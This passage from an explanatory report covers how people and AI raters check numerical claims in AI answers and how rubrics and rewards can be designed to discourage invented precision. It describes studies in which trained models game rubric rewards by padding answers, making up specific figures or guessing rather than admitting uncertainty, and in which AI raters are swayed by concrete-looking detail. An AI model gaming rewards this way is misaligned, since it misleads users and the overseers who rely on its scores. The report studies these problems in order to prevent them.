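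The method can also miss numerical errors, because the AI's confidence measures how often its runs reach the same verdict. If it finds the Norwegian dental study and makes the same careless comparison in every run, it will be wrong with 100% confidence, and no person will check the sentence. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 125 had confidence above the threshold. These confident errors would do the most damage in training, because a model could earn rewards by repeating them. A team can look for them by also having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

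### Evidence helps, but verdicts can mislead

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the hard sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They compared raters who had no help with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's work. Each group had about 72 people.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
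| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. One chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted score as 69.3%, but the 67.3% reported elsewhere fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.)

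Showing raters the search results and quoted evidence was the only kind of help that reliably raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong. In those cases they over-relied on the AI and would have done better alone. Showing only the overall verdict and a confidence level also caused over-reliance.

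The evidence may have been safer because it was often useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. If a quotation reads "missed appointments at nine Norwegian dental practices", a rater can notice the mismatch even if the AI did not. A paragraph explaining why the figure is well supported gives the rater less reason to look for a mismatch.

Raters relied on the AI too much even though the display warned them in several places that its work could mislead them. The researchers also offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. This bonus made unassisted raters somewhat more accurate on sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

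Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", avoided over-reliance but didn't improve their scores. They scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group, a difference well within chance. A better version of this debate might help more, because these raters had twice as much text to read as in any other set-up and the AI had no training in arguing both sides.

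Convincing reasoning also isn't a reliable sign of a correct verdict. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a test in which AI judges compared models' work at each stage of a fact-check. OpenAI's o3 earned a much higher overall rating than Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,320 against 1,084), but its verdicts were correct slightly less often (65.0% against 66.5%). Both models are from 2025, and the test did not focus on numbers.

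### What changed with practice

The researchers got the study's best overall result, 91.3%, by keeping the AI's confident verdicts and giving the hard sentences to several raters who saw the AI's evidence. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain over the first round's 89.3%, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part again.

A later round supports this suspicion. Individual raters working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly better than the earlier group with the AI's evidence. Seeing the evidence no longer made a reliable difference, and the fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

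Dividing the work by confidence still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3% when the practised raters worked alone and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. These results therefore support sending hard sentences to people more strongly than they support any particular display.

Every kind of assistance also took time. Unassisted raters in the first round took about 2.4 minutes per sentence. Those who saw the evidence in the round that produced the 91.3% took about four minutes, although they had only the harder sentences. At that pace, a rater with 15 minutes for a 500-word answer could check three or four sentences, and would still have to decide which figures matter most.

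### Combining AI verdicts with tables and charts

When the evidence for a figure is a dataset, the rater needs a way to examine it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against data on 1,724 films. A browser extension gave them four tools: an automatic check that gave a verdict, an AI chat, a sortable table and a chart builder. The AI tools used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

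Nine participants tended to start with the AI and then check its answer by hand. Six preferred to examine the data first and use the AI as a second opinion, and four did both at once. Many changed their approach along the way, and one stopped using the automatic check after a single wrong verdict.

Participants checked the AI mainly by making charts. They opened the chart builder 55 times after an automatic check had finished, and ten of the 22 participants treated a clear chart they had made themselves as decisive. But one participant found making charts "too much of a mental task" and had to rely on AI tools instead. The same person noticed that the two AI tools gave different values for the same correlation, which made the tools harder to trust.

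The article contained six claims that the researchers had written for the test: three that the data supported, two that were misleading, and one that the data could not settle. The results cover the 79 cases in which both the AI and a participant judged one of these claims.

| Type of claim | Cases | AI correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
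| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Overall, the AI was right in 71% of cases and participants in 76%. Most mistakes on misleading claims involved a single claim about dramas. Dramas did have the highest average rating in the data, but the article concluded from this that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. A chart of the ratings would confirm the number but wouldn't show that the conclusion was faulty. Participants were nearly as confident about claims they called misleading (6.3 out of 7) as about those they called verified (6.6).

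Nguyen-Truong and colleagues mainly show how people divide the work when they have a choice. Their study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the tools made people more accurate. The participants were also unusually comfortable with charts and AI, and most rating tasks don't come with a clean dataset.

The AI's failure on the last type of claim involves only five cases, but the Google DeepMind system had a similar problem. It could label a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but its overall verdict on each of the 1,918 sentences was either "accurate" or "inaccurate". Neither system can be relied on to recognise an unverifiable number, so the human rater has to check for missing support.

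### A display for raters

These results favour showing raters the AI's evidence and leaving the judgment to them. The display should show the figure in its original sentence, above a few quoted passages with links. Raters can open the full search results if the passages aren't enough.

| Choice | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Show quoted passages and search results | Accuracy on hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3% for less practised raters, and practised raters came to no measurable harm |
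| Hide the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence | Reasoning and verdicts cut accuracy to about 45% when the AI was wrong, and the fullest display harmed practised raters |
| Send people the low-confidence cases | Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and the method still helped after practice |
| Also send them some confident cases | More than half of the AI's errors were above the threshold, but nobody in the study tested this remedy |
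| Ask what the source measured, where, when and in what unit | Indirect: models often attach genuine numbers to the wrong thing and overlook changed signs |
| Offer "no support found" as a separate verdict | Both AI systems failed to use such a verdict where it was needed |
| Add a table and a chart builder when there is a dataset | Participants used charts to check the AI, but the study did not measure a gain in accuracy |

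The rater should fill in a short form stating what the source measured. If the AI filled it in, the rater might accept a wrong entry just as they might accept a wrong verdict. For the Norwegian study, the rater would write "missed appointments, dental practices, Norway" and find no date to enter. The rater would then reject the clinic answer's claim about costs without needing the AI's opinion.

Raters need separate buttons for "no support found" and "wrong" because the two ratings have different consequences. Google DeepMind's researchers counted "unsupported" as inaccurate and "can't confidently assess" as a mistake by the rater. That made accuracy easy to calculate, but a team that scores its raters this way gives them a reason to guess. If the count of 46 patients comes from private records, the rater should be able to withhold credit without claiming that the count is false.

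Teams that want raters to see the AI's verdict, for example to catch slips, should show it only after the rater has entered a decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking for a decision before showing AI advice reduced over-reliance, though their own experiments did not test this. The system should save the rater's decisions from before and after seeing the verdict, so the team can see how often raters change a correct decision to a wrong one. If that happens more often than the reverse, the team should stop showing the AI's verdict.

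## Rubrics that penalise unsupported precision

A model learns from a rater's "no support found" mark on a figure only if the mark changes the reward. A rubric can ensure this by stating in advance the penalty for an unsupported figure. But a badly worded criterion, such as "gives quantitative evidence", rewards invented figures.

### Wording the criterion

For the clinic manager's question, a team might write either of these criteria:

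- "Gives a specific figure for the saving."
- "Every figure is sourced, derived from stated inputs or marked as an estimate."

A model can always satisfy a rubric that rewards specific figures by making up a number. To satisfy one that penalises unsupported precision, it has to show where each number came from or admit that it is estimating. This second kind of rubric also suits raters with little time. Finding out whether 37.2% is true could take an hour, but a rater needs only a few seconds to see that the answer gives no source or calculation for it and doesn't label it an estimate. The rater can then use the remaining time to check whether the sources cited for other figures support them.

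The second criterion needs some small print:

- **Inputs need support too, or a label as assumptions.** Otherwise 18.4% passes because it is 46 divided by 250. Inputs that the user supplied count as supported.
- **The label belongs beside the figure.** A closing remark that "all figures are approximate" would excuse everything.
- **Common knowledge is exempt.** Nobody needs a source for twelve months in a year.
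- **Passing earns no points.** An answer without any figures meets the criterion automatically, so a bonus for meeting it would pay models to avoid numbers.

Raters should also mark each figure separately instead of giving one verdict on "every figure". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined 53,447 cases in which an AI rater marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In about a third, the criterion had several conditions and the AI rater accepted an answer that met only some of them. In another 17%, the answer made the main claim but lacked the reason or qualifier that the criterion required. An AI rater could easily make the same mistake by passing a paragraph that gives sources for only two of its four figures.

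### No credit or a deduction?

Suppose that another chatbot gives the clinic manager this plainly worded answer:

> Reminders usually reduce missed appointments. The yearly cost of missed appointments is the number your patients miss multiplied by what each one costs you. Reminders would pay for themselves if the share of that cost you expect them to prevent covers the yearly price of the service.

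The rubric gives 3 points for saying that reminders help, and 3 for helping the manager judge whether the saving would exceed the price. At face value, both answers earn all 6. The manager can compare the clinic answer's $61,300 with a supplier's quote, and the plain answer explains how to work out the saving. The clinic answer has four unsupported figures, counting "46 of 250 (18.4%)" as one.

| Treatment of figures | Clinic answer | Plain answer |
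|---|---|---|
| 2 points for giving a specific figure | 8 | 6 |
| No credit for unsupported figures | 6 | 6 |
| 1 point off for each unsupported figure | 2 | 6 |

Giving unsupported figures no credit removes the bonus for inventing them, but an answer with invented figures still scores the same as one without them. It also leaves a small incentive to add bogus sources. If a figure earns 1 point when the rater accepts its support, and a bogus source fools the rater 20% of the time, each invented figure with a bogus source gains 0.2 points on average. If the rubric also deducts 1 point when the rater rejects the support, each one loses 0.6 points on average.

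Deducting points makes the rater's own mistakes do more harm, because a correct figure wrongly marked down misses the point it should have earned and loses another. A sensible compromise is to deduct when a figure has no source, derivation or label, and to give no credit when it has a source that the rater can't open or understand.

Deductions also have to be large enough to discourage invented figures. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics for research reports. Of its 75,251 rubric items, 21.9% deduct points and the rest add them. The most important additions are worth 5 points, but no deduction exceeds 2. If an accepted figure gained 5 points and a rejected one lost 2, inventing figures would raise the expected score whenever raters missed more than about 29% of them, and hurried raters probably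 miss more than that.

A floor under the score can also cancel deductions. In the standard formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it out, the reward cannot fall below zero, so once an answer reaches zero, further invented figures are free. Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, allow negative scores in their test of how well chatbots understand Saudi dialect:

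score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / maximum points

In one evaluation of four models on 31 questions, human scorers add a penalty for each error they find in a response, because they can't list every possible mistake beforehand. Each model scored below zero on at least one question, and the lowest score was −44.8%.

Even a large deduction is weak if the model can regain the points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment in which researchers edited answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers responded by grouping related criteria, awarding points for a group only if the answer met all of them, and adding a "failure clause" that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.

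They then trained a small model with each reward and scored it on criteria that physicians had written. The model scored 26.0 when trained with the ordinary sum and 36.8 with the grouped version, but it had scored 54.1 before training. The grouped version without the failure clauses still reached 34.5, so most of the gain over the ordinary sum came from the grouping. Voiding therefore has some support, though training still made the answers worse on this measure. In the clinic rubric, a failure clause could void the 3 points for judging the saving if the judgment depends on an unsupported figure. The clinic answer would then score 3.

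### Grading what remains without the figures

A rater can get a similar result without writing a clause for each item. They replace each unsupported figure with wording only as precise as the evidence supports, then grade the revised text. For example, 18.4% becomes "about a fifth" if the evidence supports that, or "some" if it supports no particular size.

For the clinic answer, the rule leaves something like this:

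> Missed appointments cost clinics money. Some patients fail to attend. Reminders may reduce this cost.

This still earns 3 points for saying that reminders help, but loses the other 3 because it doesn't let the manager compare the saving with the price. The plain answer contains no figures and keeps its 6 points. If the rubric also deducts a point for each unsupported figure, the clinic answer falls to −1.

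The rule is meant to stop unsupported figures from influencing the rest of the grade. A rater who has noticed that $61,300 lacks a source may still feel that the answer is well informed and give it a higher score for clarity or depth. Reading the answer without the figures makes it obvious how little it says. With AI raters, one model could rewrite the answer without the figures and another could grade that version without seeing the original.

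The reading rule is a proposal that apparently no one has tested directly. The rubric experiments below are relevant to the problem it addresses, but none compares raters who use the rule with raters who don't. The rule could fail in practice because rewriting takes time, the rewriting model may change more than the figures, and a rater who wrongly decides that a figure lacks support will erase useful information.

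### The savings question in RubricBench

Many teams have a language model write their rubrics, because each question needs its own. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers. They chose pairs that were hard to judge, often because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks for each question without seeing the answers.

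One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate or saying how often interest is added. Response A asked for the rate and calculated nothing, while Response B assumed 3% and computed the savings.

The human rubric checked whether the response identified the missing information, avoided a specific calculation based on guesses, and asked the user for what was missing, so it favoured Response A. The model-written rubric checked whether the arithmetic was right given the response's assumptions. This led the AI rater to reject Response A for lacking a numerical result and to accept Response B. Zhang and colleagues call this "False Precision Bias".

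The guess changes the answer a lot. If the user meant a single deposit of 120,000 with interest added yearly, it would grow to about 162,000 at 1%, 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%. The arithmetic can be correct at any of these rates, so checking it doesn't show whether the answer is right for this user.

The human rubric is stricter than the criterion proposed above, which would accept a calculation at 3% if the response clearly labelled the rate as an assumption. A team can resolve the difference by adding a rule that the response must ask for any missing input the user could easily supply. The response could still show an example with the assumed rate labelled, which would help a user who doesn't know what rate to expect.

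An earlier paper, *OffsetBias* (2024), describes a similar preference in AI raters. When a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, a good response asks for it. But AI raters tend to prefer a response that summarises an imaginary document.

### How much human-written criteria help

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often AI raters chose the same answer as people. The raters worked without a rubric, with one they wrote themselves, or with the human rubric.

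| AI rater | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between DeepSeek's own rubrics and the human ones was 27 percentage points, and it ranged from 22 to 28 across the seven models compared. Some scores without a rubric are below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers picked pairs in which appearances mislead. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Most of these questions were not about numbers.

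Having the models write more rubrics didn't help, but a few human-written criteria did. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own rubrics and 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric. This suggests a team should write its own criteria for figures, even if a model writes the rest.

Raters can misapply good criteria. In one case, an AI rater noted that a response failed a mandatory requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. A team can prevent this particular mistake by having the AI mark each criterion and a program add up the points.

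*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) found that, under rubrics from 11 automatic generators, answers that broke a known requirement of the task beat honest ones in 8% to 26% of cases. When the rubrics accurately included the requirement, this happened in none of 45 cases. The exact rates are uncertain, because one fixed set of rule-breaking answers succeeded between 33% and 76% of the time depending on how the researchers verified the results.

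### Why "must contain" items reward padding

Rubric items can check whether an answer contains something, such as a specific figure (presence items), or avoids something, such as an invented figure (absence items). Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 items from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics for training. Presence items carried 90.2% of the points and absence items 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Nearly half of all points were for stating a specific fact, while 3.6% were for being free of errors.

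(These are shares of points, not of items. A later paper on rubrics repeats them as shares of items, which is the kind of slip that a search for matching digits would miss.)

Such a rubric rewards each additional fact and rarely penalises a wrong or needless one. If a sentence has a 10% chance of meeting another item and loses no points otherwise, adding it raises the expected reward. Listing what a good answer should contain is also much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Even in HealthBench, a set of medical test questions with rubrics written by physicians, presence items carry 76.1% of the points and absence items 22.5%.

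Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a fairly accurate AI rater, and compared its answers before and after training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presence items met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence items met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Completeness (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 4.00 |
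| Conciseness (1 to 7) | 5.71 | 2.80 |

Three leading AI models gave the scores out of 7 without seeing the rubric. They preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't.

As training progressed, answers that met more presence items also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to presence items. That suggests the model made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The total matters more than the share to a user who acts on a false claim. This correlation doesn't prove that presence items caused the errors.

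The obvious remedy is to add or enlarge penalties, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommended negative criteria for common errors and more weight for factual correctness than for style. But changing the weights alone has achieved little in experiments. In the clinical study that tested grouped criteria, a reweighted rubric scored 25.3 on the physicians' criteria, against 26.0 for the ordinary one.

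### FORK: scoring each sentence

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, changed the formula instead. Their reward, called FORK, combines two numbers:

- C, the coverage, is the share of the rubric's points that the answer earns.
- S is the share of its sentences that are both needed and factually correct.

The reward is:

(1 + β²) × S × C / (β² × S + C)

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. When β is 1, the score is the harmonic mean of coverage and S, the share of sentences that are needed and correct, so it stays low if either is low. An answer that covers 80% of the rubric with an S of 30% scores 0.44. If cutting the padding lowers coverage to 70% but raises S to 60%, the score rises to 0.65.

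An AI rater decides which sentences are needed by first matching them to the rubric items the answer meets. Each item has one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. The rater then sets a minimum credit for that answer and counts sentences below it as unneeded. It also removes repetition among the sentences that pass.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with several rewards. GPT-5.4, which was not shown the rubric, then compared the trained model's medical answers with the untrained model's. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers.

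| Reward | Coverage | Needed and correct sentences | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage with heavier absence items | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage with new criteria during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference of an AI rater | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
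| FORK's formula with a simpler test of need | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The paper's reward won 68.0% of comparisons, against 10.6% for the best rival reward based on coverage, which adds criteria during training. The ordinary coverage reward won 3.1%.

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be "correct and supported". Adding them as extra rubric items produced a win rate of 4.3%. Building the same two requirements into FORK's formula and applying them to each sentence produced a win rate of 44.0%. One likely reason is that a long answer fails a yes-or-no test of the whole text at its first false sentence, so further false sentences don't change the result, whereas each one lowers S in the formula. A single rubric item such as "every figure has support" could have the same problem, which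 is another reason to count unsupported figures individually.

FORK's advantage over some alternatives is less certain. Rewarding an AI rater's overall preference produced nearly as high a win rate, though lower coverage. When the researchers gave the judge different instructions, FORK won 84.8% of comparisons and the version with the simpler test of need won 84.6%. FORK also prevented most of the accuracy loss seen with the ordinary coverage reward, but it didn't improve on the untrained model. Its answers scored 4.81 out of 7 for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 for the ordinary coverage reward and 4.90 for the untrained model.

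FORK's AI rater judges claims without looking them up. It is instructed to rely on the medical knowledge it already has and to mark any claim it can't confirm as "uncertain". A common example in the instructions is "a very specific figure", and the rater can't base confirmation on "a source you would have to assume exists". Since only correct sentences count towards S, an uncertain figure presumably adds nothing to it.

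Penalising unsupported precision discourages invented decimals, but it would also discount a correct figure from a paper that the AI rater doesn't know. A team that wants properly sourced figures to earn credit would have to give the rater the sources or a search tool. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another reward that explicitly credits both coverage and support for an answer's content.

### AI raters' preference for specific detail

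An AI rater's preferences can weaken even a well-worded criterion. *OffsetBias* defines "concreteness bias" as the tendency to find a response more credible when it has specific details, including numerical values, citations of authorities and complex terms. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), this bias is harmful because raters neglect whether those details are correct, which encourages models to make things up.

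Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using 362 pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model rewrote each pair, adding specific detail to the worse answer and removing it from the better one, while changing as little else as possible. The researchers then counted how many of an AI rater's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

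| AI rater | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% |
| Auto-J-13B | 75.1% |

Strong general-purpose models mostly resisted the added detail. Auto-J, a model trained specifically to judge answers, was the most susceptible. Seven reward models ranged from 7.8% to 38.2%. A team therefore can't assume that a specialised judge is safer, and should test the one it uses.

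The low rates may somewhat understate how often added details mislead raters. The researchers kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer, which probably removed pairs that would fool a strong model. The added details included technical terms as well as numbers, so the results don't isolate the effect of numerical precision.

### Do these criteria reward vagueness?

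The main objection to penalising unsupported figures is that a correct, precise answer can score lower than a vague one. A pharmacist who gives the right dose without citing a source would lose a point, while one who says "take the usual amount" would not. The objection is valid, because the criterion tests whether an answer shows its support, and some correct answers don't.

FORK's results show that the risk of empty answers depends on the scoring. When the researchers replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average of S and C, coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, while the share of needed and correct sentences rose slightly. The simple average let the model make up for saying less by making fewer mistakes. With the harmonic mean and β set to 1.25, coverage was 35.8%, the same as under the ordinary reward, and answers were less than half as long. A penalty for bad content therefore need not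 make answers empty, provided that the scoring also penalises leaving out important content.

For figures, a rubric can do this by adding a point when the question calls for a quantity and the answer gives a supported figure or a labelled estimate. Suppose the plain answer to the clinic manager also said: "For example, if patients miss 700 appointments a year and each costs you $200, the total is $140,000. Both inputs are assumptions, so use your own." With one point for the estimate and one off for each unsupported figure, the scores would be:

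| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain answer with a labelled example | 7 |
| Plain answer | 6 |
| Clinic answer | 2 |

"Take the usual amount" should lose points too, because it doesn't answer a question about a dose. Asking for more information is not always a good response either. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues list responding with a question instead of an answer as one way to violate an instruction. Counting it as a violation is reasonable when the user has already given enough information to answer, but the person asking about savings had not.

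The pharmacist's correct dose would still lose a point for lacking a source. A model can avoid the deduction by citing one, which is useful on a medical question because the user can check the dose. For questions where a source would add little, the team can widen the exemption for common knowledge, or give unsourced figures no credit instead of a deduction. Both changes also reduce the penalty for inventing figures, so the team should make them only where its raters know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong figure.

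## Rewarding honest rounding

A rubric can penalise unsupported figures, but a model often has enough information to give a rough one. That information may support "about 4 million" but not "3.74 million". Training should then reward the rounded figure more than either the falsely precise one or no figure at all.

### Accuracy against informativeness

A coarse estimate is more likely to be right, but it tells people less. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates and found that their preferences fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness. This helps explain why most people preferred a narrow range that missed the true value of $22.5 billion to a wide one that contained it.

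The two researchers measure an error against the precision the speaker claimed. They divide the distance from the middle of the range to the truth by the width of the range, so a miss of a given size counts for more when the range is narrower. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987, so an estimate of "140–150" is off by 14 with a width of 10, a ratio of 1.4. An estimate of "130–132" would be off by 28 with a width of 2, a ratio of 14.

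Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, pointed out that listeners reward an estimate's informativeness and its accuracy at different times. They can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but they learn whether it was accurate only when the true value becomes known. A rater who never looks a figure up doesn't learn whether it was accurate.

People round when they are unsure, but not enough. Yaniv and Foster gave 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions and let them choose the unit of each answer, for example a year, a decade or a century. On every scale except the coarsest, which always contained the truth, the students were right between 37% and 56% of the time. If they had answered everything on the finest scale, they would have been right only 5% of the time. Another 43 people gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, but only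 43% of these contained the truth. A typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) explain part of this. Someone who knows little may have no answer that is both informative and likely to be correct, and people often respond by giving one more precise than their confidence justifies. A "don't know" option lets them avoid this, so a reward for honest rounding needs to allow that answer too.

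### Answers at several levels of detail

Most tests of factual knowledge accept one level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) proposed a test that accepts several, so that both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are correct dates for Barack Obama's birth. The test scores each answer separately for accuracy and informativeness. The paper also introduced DRAG, which samples several answers from a model and returns the most specific answer consistent with them. DRAG's accuracy was nearly 20 points higher when coarser answers counted.

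DRAG coarsens an answer after the model has produced its guesses. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give the coarser answer directly. They asked each model 20 times for the birth and death dates and places of well-known people, and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared. If the answers disagreed on the day but agreed on 1879, the model learned to say 1879. If they agreed on nothing, it learned to say "I don't know".

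To score the results, the researchers gave a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. A correct date earned:

log(1,000 years / width of the answer) / log(1,000 years / 1 day)

An exact day therefore earns 1 point, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A model that is certain of the year should add the day only if it is more than 77% sure that the day is correct.

The table gives average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. The fixed rule rounds every date to the same level of precision. The researchers used the test answers to choose the level that gave the best possible score.

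| Model | Before training | Fixed rule | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

On dates, all four models improved. Two clearly beat the fixed rule of always giving the year, so those two had learned something subtler. Gemma, the largest, would have done better by following the rule. On places, the three smaller models improved and Gemma got slightly worse.

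No published experiment seems to have trained a model to choose how many digits of a quantity to state. The closest work involves dates, since giving a year instead of a day is a kind of rounding. But dates have a few fixed levels of precision, such as day, month and year, while a price or a percentage can be rounded to any precision.

### What a simple reward pays for

Suppose someone asks how many million medical appointments patients in a certain country miss each year. The model's knowledge amounts to a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3.74 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Both numbers are invented. The model can give three, two or one significant figures:

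| Answer | Range implied by rounding | Chance that the truth lies in it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.74 | 3.735 to 3.745 | 1% |
| 3.7 | 3.65 to 3.75 | 10% |
| 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 70% |

Now suppose that an answer earns one point per significant figure if it is correct or if nobody checks it, and loses *L* points if a rater checks it and finds it wrong. If raters check a share *c* of answers, and *s* is the chance that the truth lies in the implied range, an answer with *k* figures earns on average:

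k − c(1 − s)(k + L)

Saying nothing earns zero.

| Loss | Share checked | "3.74" | "3.7" | "4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.60 | 1.73 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 100% | −0.96 | −0.70 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.71 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 25% | −0.22 | −0.70 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 50% | −3.44 | −3.41 | −0.67 |

With a loss of one, answers with three figures score best until raters check about 60% of answers, far more than hurried raters are likely to check. With a loss of ten, one figure becomes the best answer when raters check about 21%, but above 30% the model does better to say nothing. The larger loss therefore produces honest rounding only within this narrow range. Two figures are never the best choice, because "3.7" gives up a point and is still wrong 90% of the time.

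Giving unchecked answers no reward removes the dependence on the checking rate. With a loss of one, the three answers then score −0.96, −0.70 and 0.39 for each check, so "4" is the best answer whether raters check 5% of figures or all of them. However, most correct figures also get no reward, so the model learns more slowly. The change also works only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answer. If raters skip figures that look hard to verify, the model can still avoid a penalty by giving such figures.

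Allowing ranges also helps. Giving one point per significant figure is the same as giving one point for every tenfold narrowing of a starting range from 0 to 10. On that scale, "3 to 4.5" is worth 0.82 points, and it has a 94% chance of containing the truth. Even if every answer is checked and a wrong one loses ten points, "3 to 4.5" scores 0.16 on average, while "4" scores -2.33. If the model can only round to whole digits, it has to choose between a range that is too narrow and one ten times as wide, whereas a stated range can have a width in between.

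### All-or-nothing grading rewards guessing

Many tests of language models are cruder than this example because they give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading is a major reason models keep inventing details. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know" or a vaguer answer that the grader won't accept, so a model does better to say "September 30" than "Sometime in autumn". Nine of ten popular tests they examined used this kind of grading.

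Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than *t* sure. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (although the paper prints 2), and 9 for 90%.

The formula assumes that someone marks every answer. If raters check only a share *c* and unchecked answers count as correct, the penalty that keeps the same threshold is:

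1 / (c(1 − t)) − 1

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 3 points to 7 when raters check half of the answers, and to 39 when they check a tenth. A correct figure marked wrong by mistake would then lose 39 points, which is another reason to leave unchecked answers out of the reward.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not account for the size of an error. It marks 3.8 and 380 as equally wrong when the true value is 3.7, and it does not treat rounded answers differently.

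Leading models still guess often. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many wrong answers as right ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% sure. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model didn't get right where it guessed instead of refusing. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with the highest accuracy, 67%, and a score of 43. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model was wrong on about 24% of all questions, which is nearly three quarters of those it didn't get right.

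A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful, though. The lowest on the same list was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B.

### Accepted error margins

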